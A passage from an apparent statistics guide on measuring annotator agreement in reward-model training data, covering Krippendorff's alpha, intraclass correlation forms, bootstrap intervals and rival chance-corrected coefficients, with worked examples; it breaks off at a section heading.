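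Coin-toss names are the right choice for checking a reward model's training data. The reward model receives two texts without the names of the systems that wrote them, so it has to learn from the labels what makes X's responses better. Raters' agreement that X's response is better is the information it needs for this. System names are useful for a narrower question, such as whether raters agree on which prompts a generally weaker system handles well.

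The difference shows up in data from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for which seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without this training. The study named each story by its random position on the screen. On the question of which story provoked more emotion, two readers agreed 54.1% of the time and alpha was 0.082. Naming the stories by model left agreement at 54.1% but reduced alpha to −0.006. The readers gave the reasoning models 65% of their votes on this question, so the expected disagreement was 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.456, slightly below the observed 0.459. Across all six questions, naming the stories by model lowered average alpha from 0.070 to 0.048.

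Naming the stories by screen position worked because all seven readers saw each pair in the same order, so "left" meant the same story to everyone. If a study shuffles the order within each pair separately for each rater, as de Langis and colleagues' study did, alpha will be near 0 however reliable the raters are, unless the analyst first converts "left" and "right" into fixed names for the two responses.

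When all raters do see the same order, it is better to name the labels by position than by a new coin toss, because alpha then corrects for a shared habit of favoring one side. Suppose that raters don't read the responses and click on the right-hand one 60% of the time. They agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs. If the labels are "left" and "right", chance agreement is also 52% and alpha is 0, as it should be. If the labels are coin-toss names, chance agreement is 50% and alpha is 0.04. This error is small, but it grows as the habit gets stronger.

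Files that store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response cause a related problem. If the first rater's choice determines which response goes in the "chosen" column, that rater's label is always "chosen". If a second rater agrees 73% of the time, 73% of that rater's labels are also "chosen", which makes "chosen" 86.5% of all labels. The expected disagreement is then about 0.23 and alpha is −0.16. With two raters, this way of naming the responses makes alpha negative whenever there is any disagreement. Renaming the responses at random solves the problem.

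### Twice the agreement minus one

If a coin toss decides the names, each name will get about half the labels, and the expected disagreement will be close to 0.5. Writing a for the observed agreement:

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − a) / 0.5 = 2a − 1

For binary choices, alpha is about twice the observed agreement, minus one. For example, 60% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.20. The alpha of 0.25 that de Langis and colleagues found implies that two of their workers chose the same response about 62% or 63% of the time.

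In the ten-pair example, the rule gives 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36 instead of 0.385. The values differ because alpha's expected disagreement is based on drawing two labels without replacement. After an A is drawn, a B is slightly more likely, which raises the expected disagreement by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of labels. The factor is 25/24 here and practically 1 with hundreds of labels.

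The rule breaks down when one label is much more common than the other. The table shows alpha for 73% agreement in a large sample:

| Share of the commoner label | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.46 |
| 55% | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.480 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.420 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.320 | 0.16 |

A 60 to 40 split between the two names barely changes alpha, and assigning the names by coin toss rarely produces a split that uneven in a reasonably large sample. With 300 pairs, the more common name will usually have less than 56% of the labels. A large gap between the reported alpha and (2 × reported agreement − 1) therefore suggests that the responses had meaningful names, such as the names of systems, or that raters strongly favoured one side of the screen.

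The story study reports both agreement and alpha for all six of its questions, so it is possible to check the rule:

| Question | Observed agreement | Twice agreement minus one | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Emotion provocation | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.042 | 0.018 |
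| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The largest gap is for narrative complexity. Given the two figures, one side of the screen must have received about 58% of the votes on this question. The readers may have favoured that side, or the more complex stories may have appeared there more often by chance.

### Ties and degrees of preference

So far every disagreement has counted the same. When raters can choose a tie or say how strong their preference is, alpha can weight the disagreements by multiplying each mismatch by a number that depends on the two labels, called the squared distance:

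observed disagreement = (1/n) × sum of (entry for labels c and k in the coincidence matrix × squared distance between c and k)

expected disagreement = 1/(n(n − 1)) × sum of (number of c labels × number of k labels × squared distance between c and k)

Both sums run over every cell of the matrix. Krippendorff defines several distance functions, three of which suit preference labels:

- Nominal: the squared distance is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ.
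- Interval: each label has a number, and the squared distance is the square of the difference between the two numbers.
- Ordinal: only the order of the labels matters. The distance between two labels is the number of times raters used the labels lying between them, plus half the number of times they used each of the two labels themselves. The squared distance is the square of this.

Only the relative sizes of the distances matter, because multiplying them all by the same number scales the observed and expected disagreement equally. With the interval distance function, alpha is closely related to the ICC.

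When raters can choose A, tie or B, the nominal function treats a disagreement between A and tie as just as serious as one between A and B. If the options are coded as −1, 0 and 1, the interval function gives A and tie a squared distance of 1, and A and B a squared distance of 4. The ordinal function gives the same 1 to 4 ratio if raters use A and B equally often, because the tie then lies halfway between them.

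Suppose that two raters label 100 pairs. Both choose A on 30 pairs, B on another 30 and a tie on six. On ten pairs, one chooses A and the other B. On the remaining 24, one chooses a tie and the other picks a side, which is A half the time and B half the time. Alpha depends heavily on what happens to the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Nominal distance | 0.46 |
| Interval or ordinal distance | 0.61 |
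| Ties deleted as missing labels | 0.72 |

Deleting the ties gives the highest figure, 0.72, because it removes 24 disagreements. Each of these pairs has only one label left, so the algorithm drops it. The figure therefore covers only the pairs on which both raters chose a response. It is a poor guide to the reliability of training data with one label per pair. Even if the team leaves ties out of training, the data will still include many pairs that one rater labelled A and another would have called a tie.

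Labels that record strength of preference can be numbered in more than one way. If the options are "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better", the obvious numbers are 1 to 4, but −2, −1, 1 and 2 leave room for a missing midpoint. The ordinal column assumes that raters use each "slightly" option 40% of the time and each "much" option 10% of the time. Its figures are scaled so that the smallest is 1.

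| Disagreement | Nominal | Interval, 1 to 4 | Interval, −2 to 2 without 0 | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better, A slightly better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A slightly better, B slightly better | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| A much better, B slightly better | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6.8 |
| A much better, B much better | 1 | 9 | 16 | 13.0 |

In the top row, the raters agree about which response is better and differ only about how much, while in the row below they disagree about which is better. The numbers 1 to 4 give these two disagreements the same weight, while the numbers with a gap at zero give the second four times the weight of the first. The ordinal figures depend on how often raters use each option. If raters used each "much" option 40% of the time and each "slightly" option 10% of the time, a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" would count 0.16 times as much as one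 between "A much better" and "A slightly better".

The choice of distance function can change alpha substantially. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Their ratings gave an alpha of 0.48 with the nominal function and 0.76 with the ordinal or interval function, because most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. An alpha for graded labels therefore means little unless reported with the distance function and any numbers assigned to the labels.

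A team should choose the distance function before seeing the results, according to how it will use the labels. If it will reduce the labels to A or B before training, it should do the same before computing alpha, because disagreements about strength won't affect the reward model. If it will train on the strengths as numbers, it should use the interval function with those numbers. The ordinal function suits labels whose order is clear but whose spacing is not, unless raters rarely use the middle options.

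### A confidence interval by resampling pairs

Statisticians have no exact formula for how much alpha varies from sample to sample. The usual solution is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole dataset and draws new samples from it. For preference labels, it works as follows:

1. Draw pairs at random from the overlap sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample has as many pairs as the original. Keep all the labels on a pair together.
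2. Compute alpha for the new sample, including its expected disagreement.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

In the ten-pair example, one new sample might contain pairs 1 and 6 twice, omit pairs 3 and 7, and include the other six once. It would have 16 A labels and eight B labels, an observed disagreement of 8/24 = 0.33, an expected disagreement of 0.46 and an alpha of 0.28. Alpha would vary widely across other samples. Its margin of error is about ±0.47 by a standard approximation, so ten pairs are too few to distinguish useless labels from very good ones.

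Not all software follows these steps. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends drawing rater pairings instead of whole items and keeping the expected disagreement fixed. KALPHA, the free program that Hayes and Krippendorff published, also draws rater pairings. Pairings from the same item are not independent, so the resulting intervals are too narrow. When Zapf and colleagues simulated samples of 100 items, Krippendorff's 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, found that they did so 74% of the time in his simulations. The interval of 0.71 to 0.81 that Hayes and Krippendorff give for the newspaper ratings is therefore probably too narrow.

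This objection doesn't apply when every pair has exactly two labels, because each pair then contains only one pairing of labels. With three binary labels per pair and 73% agreement, drawing pairings makes the interval about a fifth too narrow, and the error usually grows with more raters.

Hughes's software drew whole items but kept the expected disagreement fixed instead of recomputing it for each sample. Hughes (2022) later argued, in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, that this was a mistake. Alpha depends on a ratio of two estimates, and fixing one of them leaves out part of the uncertainty. For binary choices with names assigned by coin toss, this has little effect, because the expected disagreement barely changes when the shares move slightly away from 50%. The effect is larger when the labels are system names or when one label is much more common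 than the others.

Even a correct bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow in very small samples, because the new samples contain many duplicates and so vary too little. Hughes recommends the jackknife for these cases, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes. He tried it on a 12-item example of Krippendorff's, for which alpha is 0.74. The older bootstrap gave an interval from 0.46 to 1.00, while the jackknife, with a slightly different estimate of alpha, gave 0.23 to 0.95. Removing one item, on which four raters gave four different labels, raised alpha to 0.86. In a dataset of 365 items, the two methods gave nearly the same interval.

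Overlap samples of several hundred pairs are large enough for the bootstrap. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues with 200 items, 95% intervals from resampling whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time. For 1,200 pairs with two labels each and an alpha of 0.46, the interval should run from about 0.41 to 0.51, consistent with the simple margin of error for agreement. A much narrower interval suggests an error in the software or its settings.

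If several pairs share a prompt, the bootstrap should draw prompts and keep all the pairs for each prompt together. Like the simple margin for agreement, the interval leaves out the variation between raters. The story study illustrates how much this can matter, although its example is the share of votes that the reasoning models won, not alpha. Across 18 combinations of question and models, the 95% interval excluded an even split in ten when the researchers resampled story pairs, but in only five when they resampled the seven readers instead. With 300 raters who label ten pairs each, the choice of raters matters much less because each rater has little influence on the result.

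## Computing the intraclass correlation for graded ratings

The ICC is the share of the variance in graded ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from the raters, who vary in harshness and disagree about particular responses. The ICC has several forms because harshness matters for some uses of the scores but not others, and because averaging several raters' scores removes part of the error.

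### Splitting the variance of 15 scores

Suppose three raters score the same five responses from 1 to 5, and rater 3 is harsh.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Mean | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.87 |

The analysis of variance turns this table into four mean squares, each of which is a sum of squared differences divided by the number of differences that are free to vary:

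- Between responses: square the distance of each response's mean from the overall mean, add up the five squares, multiply by the three raters and divide by 4. The result is 4.267.
- Between raters: do the same with the three raters' means, multiply by the five responses and divide by 2. The result is 3.267.
- Residual: subtract from each score what its row and column means predict, add up the squares of what is left and divide by 8. The result is 0.267.
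- Within responses: square the distance of each score from its own response's mean, ignoring who gave it, add up the squares and divide by 10. The result is 0.867.

The mean square between responses overstates the differences in quality. Even if all five responses were equally good, their means would differ a little by chance. With three raters, this mean square estimates three times the response variance plus the residual variance, and the mean square between raters has the same structure. Subtracting the residual gives the variances themselves:

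response variance = (4.267 − 0.267) / 3 = 1.333

rater variance = (3.267 − 0.267) / 5 = 0.600

residual variance = 0.267

The three variance components sum to 2.2. Differences between the responses account for 61% of this, differences in the raters' harshness for 27% and the residual for 12%. The residual combines a rater's lasting opinion of a particular response with the wavering that would make the same rater give it another score next week. Only having the same rater score the same response more than once can separate the two.

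### Six forms and their formulas

Shrout and Fleiss label each form with two numbers, such as ICC(2,1). The second number says how many ratings go into each score, either one or the mean of k. The first number stands for the design of the study:

- Case 1: each response has its own set of raters. An analysis of such data is "one-way" because it can sort the scores only by response. It can't tell harshness from the residual and counts both as error.
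- Case 2: every rater scores every response, so the analysis is "two-way", by response and by rater. The raters stand for a larger population. ICC(2,1) measures agreement, which means that harshness counts as error.
- Case 3: every rater scores every response, and these are the only raters of interest. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, which leaves harshness out.

The formulas below use four mean squares: B between responses, W within responses, J between raters and E for the residual. There are n = 5 responses and k = 3 raters. Many papers use McGraw and Wong's later notation, in which A stands for agreement and C for consistency.

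| Form | Later name | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | 0.57 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E + k(J − E)/n) | 0.61 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E) | 0.83 |
| ICC(1,3) | ICC(k) | (B − W) / B | 0.80 |
| ICC(2,3) | ICC(A,k) | (B − E) / (B + (J − E)/n) | 0.82 |
| ICC(3,3) | ICC(C,k) | (B − E) / B | 0.94 |

The intraclass correlations for one rater are the variance shares from before. The agreement coefficient is 1.333 / 2.2 = 0.61. The consistency coefficient leaves the rater variance out of the denominator, which gives 1.333 / 1.6 = 0.83.

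The same 15 scores thus yield values from 0.57 to 0.94, and the range can be wider. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, with four raters and six items, ICC(1,1) is 0.17, ICC(2,1) is 0.29, ICC(3,1) is 0.71 and ICC(3,4) is 0.91. The last form is also called Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.

ICC(1,1) is slightly lower than ICC(2,1) here, although both count harshness as error. All three raters scored all five responses, so rater 3's harshness lowered every response's mean equally and did not add to the spread between the means. The one-way formula still subtracts part of that spread as if harshness had caused it, which reduces the estimated response variance from 1.333 to 1.133. A two-way form is therefore the better choice when every rater has scored every response.

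Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rater forms before deciding on a model. If the three values are close, the raters are about equally harsh and the one-way form is sufficient. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the raters differ in harshness, and the team should report both. A standard test for this difference divides the mean square between raters by the residual mean square. In the example, the ratio is 3.267 / 0.267 = 12.25. If the three raters were equally harsh, a ratio that large would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

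Five responses are enough to detect one harsh rater but far too few to measure reliability. By Shrout and Fleiss's formulas, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.93 for ICC(1,1) and from 0.42 to 0.98 for ICC(3,1). More responses would narrow both intervals. They would narrow the interval for ICC(2,1) less, because it also depends on how much harshness varies in the wider population of raters, and three raters are too few to estimate that well. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, ask researchers to report which form of the ICC they used, why they chose it and the interval. They had found that teams developing questionnaires for drug trials used different formulas, often without identifying them, so the results could not be compared.

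### Why interval alpha is close to the one-way form

Krippendorff's alpha with the interval distance function can use the same scores. Two scores for the same response differ by 1.733 on average after squaring, which is twice the mean square within responses. Two scores drawn at random from all 15 have an average squared difference of 3.676, which is twice their overall variance of 1.838. The factors of two cancel:

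alpha = 1 − 0.867 / 1.838 = 0.53

ICC(1,1) can be written in the same way:

ICC(1,1) = 1 − 0.867 / 2.000 = 0.57

Alpha and the one-way ICC both compare the disagreement within responses, including differences in rater harshness, with the total variance. Because alpha ignores who gave each score, it can't set harshness aside as ICC(3,1) does. The two results differ only because they estimate the total variance differently. Alpha uses the variance of the 15 scores, which slightly underestimates the total variance for the whole population of responses because the scores come from only five responses. The one-way ICC adds its estimates of the response variance (1.133) and the variance within responses (0.867).

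This difference shrinks as the number of responses grows. If 100 responses produced the same mean squares, alpha would be 0.565 and ICC(1,1) 0.567. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 and an ICC(1,1) of 0.572 for 7,080 grades of search results.

The correspondence also holds for binary preference labels. Coding A as 0 and B as 1 makes the interval and nominal distances identical, so in a large sample the one-way ICC nearly equals nominal alpha, and a team gains nothing by reporting both.

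### Which form fits which use

Consistency is the right measure when a team turns ratings into preferences by having each rater score both responses in a pair and taking the higher-scored one as preferred. A rater who scores everything one point lower lowers both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. In the example, rater 3 gave responses 1 and 2 scores of 3 and 2, while the other two raters gave them 5 and 4, but all three put response 1 one point above response 2. For two responses chosen at random, the difference between a rater's scores has twice the response variance and twice the residual variance of a single score, so its reliability is also 0.83.

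Only a constant harshness cancels in this way. Rater 2 puts four points between responses 1 and 4, while rater 3 puts only two because rater 3 uses less of the scale. This mismatch adds to the residual. It does no harm if the team records only which response won, but it matters if the team also trains on the size of the gap between scores.

Comparisons between two responses are less reliable when the scores come from different raters. In nine of the example's ten pairs of responses, the mean scores differ. When the same rater scores both responses in these pairs, the response with the higher mean wins 25 of the 27 comparisons and ties the other two. When different raters score them, it wins 41 of 54, ties eight and loses five. In all five losses, rater 3 had scored the response with the higher mean.

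Regression reward models, including some trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, usually learn to predict pooled scores like these. The training data pairs each response with a score but does not identify the rater, so the model treats a 3 from rater 1 the same as a 3 from rater 3, who never gives a higher score. The relevant figure is therefore agreement, which is 0.61 in the example. If the team assigns raters at random, differences in harshness act as noise. But if rater 3 scores most of the medical questions, the model will learn to predict lower scores for medical answers, and no form of the ICC would reveal this.

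When agreement is far below consistency, researchers can correct for differences in raters' harshness. Shrout and Fleiss point out that analysing each judge's ratings separately and then pooling the results removes these differences. For a reward model, the simplest equivalent is to subtract each rater's mean from their scores before pooling. In the example, this could raise the reliability of a single score from 0.61 towards 0.83. It works only if each rater has scored many responses and all raters received a similar mix. Otherwise, the subtraction also removes real differences in quality.

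Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. John Bartko, who had helped develop the ICC for raters, argued in 1976 that it never does. Shrout and Fleiss replied that when one judge rates everything in a study, the judge's harshness shifts all scores equally and can't affect their correlation with anything else. The same argument applies to a reward model trained on one rater's scores, because lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of responses. The argument no longer holds when the scores come from more than one rater.

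Case 3 requires that the raters in the study be the only ones of interest. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2024), argue that this is seldom if ever true. Even a stable team of raters changes eventually, and if nobody wants to generalise to other raters, it is unclear what the coefficient is for. They keep consistency as a measure but treat the raters as a sample. The formulas in the table are the same under either view, so a team can still calculate ICC(3,1) to judge comparisons made by one rater, and interpret it as applying to other raters from the same pool.

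### Raters who rotate between responses

In most labelling projects, each response goes to two or three people from a large pool, and the combination varies between responses. The table of scores is then mostly empty, and the two-way formulas above don't apply. The one-way form can still be used, and it gives a fair estimate of the reliability of a single score from the pool if the pool is large and raters are assigned at random. But it doesn't separate differences in raters' harshness from other error, so the team can't use it to judge whether subtracting each rater's mean would help.

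A mixed model can estimate the variances needed for the intraclass correlation even when each rater has scored only some of the responses. It describes each score as the overall mean plus an effect of the response, an effect of the rater and a residual. Software then searches for the variances of these last three terms that make the collected scores most probable. Each rater must share responses with other raters, because otherwise a harsh rater can't be distinguished from one who was given poor responses.

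In *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025) compared three ways to fit such a model, using simulated incomplete data with known variances. Maximum likelihood estimation of the model just described performed best in accuracy, software reliability and speed. They combined it with Monte Carlo intervals, for which the software draws many plausible sets of variances and calculates the ICC for each. They published the R code.

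Once a team knows the three variances, it can predict the reliability of arrangements it hasn't tried. Ten Hove and colleagues give the example of 600 videos of children at play. In a pilot study with 60 of the videos, six assistants each rate 20, so every video gets two ratings. The variances from the pilot show whether using one assistant per video would be reliable enough for the rest.

The prediction has to allow for the fact that harshness cancels only between responses that share raters. The guidelines of 2024 give the error variance for comparing responses as:

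error variance = q × rater variance + residual variance / k

Here k is the number of raters per response. If that number varies, k is its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to responses with few raters. q measures how little the raters overlap. It is 0 when the same raters score every response and rises to 1/k when no two responses share a rater. If a pool of R raters divides the work evenly and at random, q is about 1/k − 1/R.

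With the variances from the five-response example and two ratings per response, the reliability of the mean score for comparing responses would be as follows:

| Who scores the responses | q | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| The same two raters every time | 0 | 0.91 |
| Two from a pool of six | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Two from a pool of 40 | 0.475 | 0.76 |
| Two new raters every time | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Consistency therefore approaches agreement as the overlap in raters shrinks. With one rating per response from a pool of 40 raters, consistency is 0.61, the same as agreement to two decimal places. A project with this design can't claim the ICC(3,1) value of 0.83 unless it compares only scores from the same rater or corrects for differences in rater harshness.

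Published studies don't always use the form of the ICC that fits their design. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had four evaluators score language models' one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. A rotating group of three evaluators scored each of the 60 interpretations. The researchers gave this rotation as their reason for using ICC(3,k), although that form requires the same raters to score every item. They reported ICCs of 0.49 to 0.55 for one evaluator and 0.74 to 0.78 for the mean of three.

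The size of the error in these figures depends on how the scores were entered into the software. If they filled three columns in no particular order, each column mixed several evaluators. Differences in harshness then ended up in the residual, and the results are close to those of the one-way form despite their label. If the analysis removed differences in harshness, the single-evaluator figures overstate the reliability of scores given by different people. The figures for averaged scores would be less inflated, because any two interpretations shared at least two of their three evaluators.

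### One rater or the mean of several

Averaging reduces error because one rater's harshness or odd opinion partly offsets another's. If k raters work independently, the error variance of their mean is the error variance of one score divided by k. The response variance stays the same. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula:

ICC of the mean of k ratings = k × ICC of one rating / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one rating)

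In the example, consistency rises from 0.833 for one rater to 3 × 0.833 / (1 + 2 × 0.833) = 0.94 for three, the value of ICC(3,3) in the table. The formula also works backwards:

ICC of one rating = ICC of the mean / (k − (k − 1) × ICC of the mean)

With enough raters, even poor ratings produce an impressive average:

| ICC of one rating | Mean of 3 | Mean of 9 | Mean of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
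| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The study reported a reliability of 0.90, which was correct for the mean of the 30 observers' ratings. But it drew conclusions about how individual observers perceive warmth, and it didn't report the reliability of a single observer's ratings, which was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula).

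In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 responses from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100, and ICC(2,k) was 0.996. Working backward from this value, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.965 for a single rater. Tiwari also reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The raters were therefore close to unanimous, which is unusual for judgements of quality. Readers need one of these two additional figures to see this, because averaging the scores of nine raters would raise a single-rater reliability of only 0.57 to 0.92.

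Schmidt and colleagues' study shows a more typical gap. They had 46 contractors grade 2,268 documents from search results on a scale from 0 to 4 for how well each answered a query, with at least three people grading each document. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, with an interval from 0.535 to 0.604, while ICC(1,k) for the mean grade was 0.802. By Koo and Li's popular cut-offs, averaging alone raises the reliability of these grades from "moderate" to "good". Schmidt and colleagues report both figures, but 0.802 is the right one for their labels, which are the mean grades. If a team trained on one grade per document from the same people, the reliability of its data would be 0.57.

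A panel's ICC rises with the number of raters, so comparisons between panels of different sizes need to be adjusted. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score material from several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to open-ended questions, the ICC was 0.899 for the students' panel and 0.632 for the models' panel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.43 for one student, 0.22 for one model and about 0.82 for a panel of six students. With six raters in each panel, the students still agreed better with one another than the models did, but the gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.18. The ICC of 0.43 for one student also means that error accounted for more of the variance in a single student's scores than differences in answer quality did.

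Solving the formula for the number of raters shows how many a project needs to reach a target:

raters needed = target × (1 − ICC of one rating) / (ICC of one rating × (1 − target))

With a single-rating ICC of 0.572, reaching a target of 0.80 takes three raters. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. That lower end is 0.535, which gives 3.5, so the target requires four raters.

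The reported ICC should match the number of ratings behind each score in the training data. If three people score every response in the overlap sample but only one scores each remaining response, the single-rating ICC describes the dataset's reliability. Averaging ratings does not remove errors that raters share.

### When all responses are about equally good

The ICC compares raters' errors with the differences between the responses, so it falls when the responses become more alike, even if the raters work as well as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the responses in the example were half as spread out in quality, while the variances for rater harshness and residual error stayed the same, the response variance would fall to a quarter, from 1.333 to 0.333. The agreement ICC would drop from 0.61 to 0.28 and the consistency ICC from 0.83 to 0.56.

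Qin and colleagues warn of this in medical research, where a questionnaire can appear unreliable only because all the patients in the study are similarly ill. The scores collected by Li and colleagues include a likely example. They compared the students' mean score for each item with the language models' mean score, on the scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, the two differed by an average of 8.5% of the scale, and the ICC was 0.52. On STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are, the average difference was larger, at 10.2%, but the ICC was 0.91. Sentence pairs can range from unrelated to identical in meaning, so even a larger disagreement is small compared with the differences between items. The exact values are uncertain because only 25 items were used from each benchmark.

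Mixing different kinds of material raises the ICC. Across all six benchmarks, the panel of language models had an ICC of 0.944 on this scale, compared with 0.632 on MT-Bench alone and 0.573 on a benchmark of summaries. Li and colleagues call the pooled figure a "reliability illusion". Items that anyone would score near the top or the bottom account for most of the variance in the pooled data.

The illusion is especially risky with preference data, because a reward model for RLHF has to compare responses to the same prompt. Some prompts are easy and get good responses from every model, while others get poor responses from every model. Suppose these differences between prompts account for half of the response variance in the example. The variance among responses to the same prompt is then 0.667 instead of 1.333, and consistency for comparing them is 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.267) = 0.71, not 0.83.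 A team can estimate this within-prompt figure by adding a prompt effect to the mixed model and leaving its variance out of the ICC.

It also helps to report the typical error in points, which is the square root of the unwanted variance and doesn't depend on how varied the responses are. In the example, a single score is off by about 0.93 points if harshness counts as error and 0.52 points if it doesn't. If a project's ICC falls from one month to the next while this error stays the same, the responses have become more alike and the raters have not become worse, so retraining them would waste money. The lower ICC still describes the new data correctly, because when two responses differ by less than the raters' typical error, a single score for each is weak evidence of which is better.

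## What counts as chance agreement, and which coefficient to report

Statisticians define chance agreement in different ways. When annotators choose between two responses randomly named A and B, the resulting coefficients are almost the same. For a rare label, such as a flag for harmful content, one coefficient can be near 0.1 and another near 0.9 on the same data.

### Rival definitions of chance

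Suppose two raters check the same 1,000 responses and mark each one as harmful or harmless:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 900 of the 1,000 responses (90%). Rater 1 flags 8% as harmful and rater 2 flags 4%, so 6% of all the labels are "harmful". The coefficients below all correct this 90% for chance agreement with the same formula and differ only in what they count as chance. Artstein and Poesio set out the first three definitions.

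Bennett's S, from 1954, assumes that raters who label by chance use all labels equally often, so chance agreement with K labels is 1/K, which is 50% here.

Scott's pi (1955) assumes that raters labeling at random would use each label as often as the real raters did on average. Chance agreement is then the sum of p_k² over the labels, where p_k is the share of label k among all labels. In the example, this is 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7%. Joseph Fleiss extended pi to more than two raters in 1971 but called the result kappa, so a "kappa" for three or more raters is often a form of pi. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pooled shares. For two raters and n items, it exceeds pi by only (1 − pi)/(2n).

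Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the two raters' shares separate. To get chance agreement, it multiplies rater 1's share by rater 2's share for each label and adds the products, which gives 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 88.6%.

Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in the 2000s, assumes that raters guess on only some of the items. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain its formula for two labels, where p is the share of either one:

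chance agreement = 1/2 × p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 2p(1 − p)

The 1/2 is the probability that two guessing raters pick the same label. The rest of the formula estimates how often raters guess. This estimate equals 1 when both labels are equally common and falls towards 0 as one of them disappears, on the assumption that evenly mixed labels indicate a difficult task. In the example, the estimate is 23%, so chance agreement is 11.3%. With K labels, chance agreement is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) divided by K − 1.

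The last column of the next table shows what the coefficients would be if the raters still agreed on 90% of the responses but each flagged half of them.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Result with 6% flags | Result with 50% flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 50.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scott's pi | 88.7% | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 88.7% | 0.114 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 88.6% | 0.120 | 0.80 |
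| Gwet's AC1 | 11.3% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Kappa is slightly higher than pi because the raters flag at different rates. If rater 1 had flagged 11% and rater 2 only 1%, and both had still flagged the same ten responses, agreement would still be 90% and pi would still be 0.113, but kappa would rise to 0.15. Artstein and Poesio answer the objection that this rewards disagreement by saying that kappa concerns the two people who produced the labels, while pi and alpha concern arbitrary raters. For preference data from a large workforce, we are usually interested in arbitrary raters.

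### High agreement with a low coefficient

The fall from 0.80 to 0.11 at a constant 90% agreement is the paradox that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. They wrote about Cohen's kappa, but Gwet (2013) points out in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* that pi and alpha behave the same way. The ICC also falls, for a similar reason, when all responses are about equally good.

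The arithmetic is easier to follow with one more quantity, the share of flags that the other rater confirms. The two raters raised 120 flags. Ten responses got a flag from both, which accounts for 20 of the 120, so the confirmation rate is 16.7%. For two labels, pi can be written in terms of this rate:

pi = (confirmation rate − share of the label) / (1 − share of the label)

This gives (0.167 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.11. When one rater flags a response, the other is more likely than usual to flag it too, but still does so only one time in six. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from the 890 responses that neither rater flagged.

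### The case against alpha

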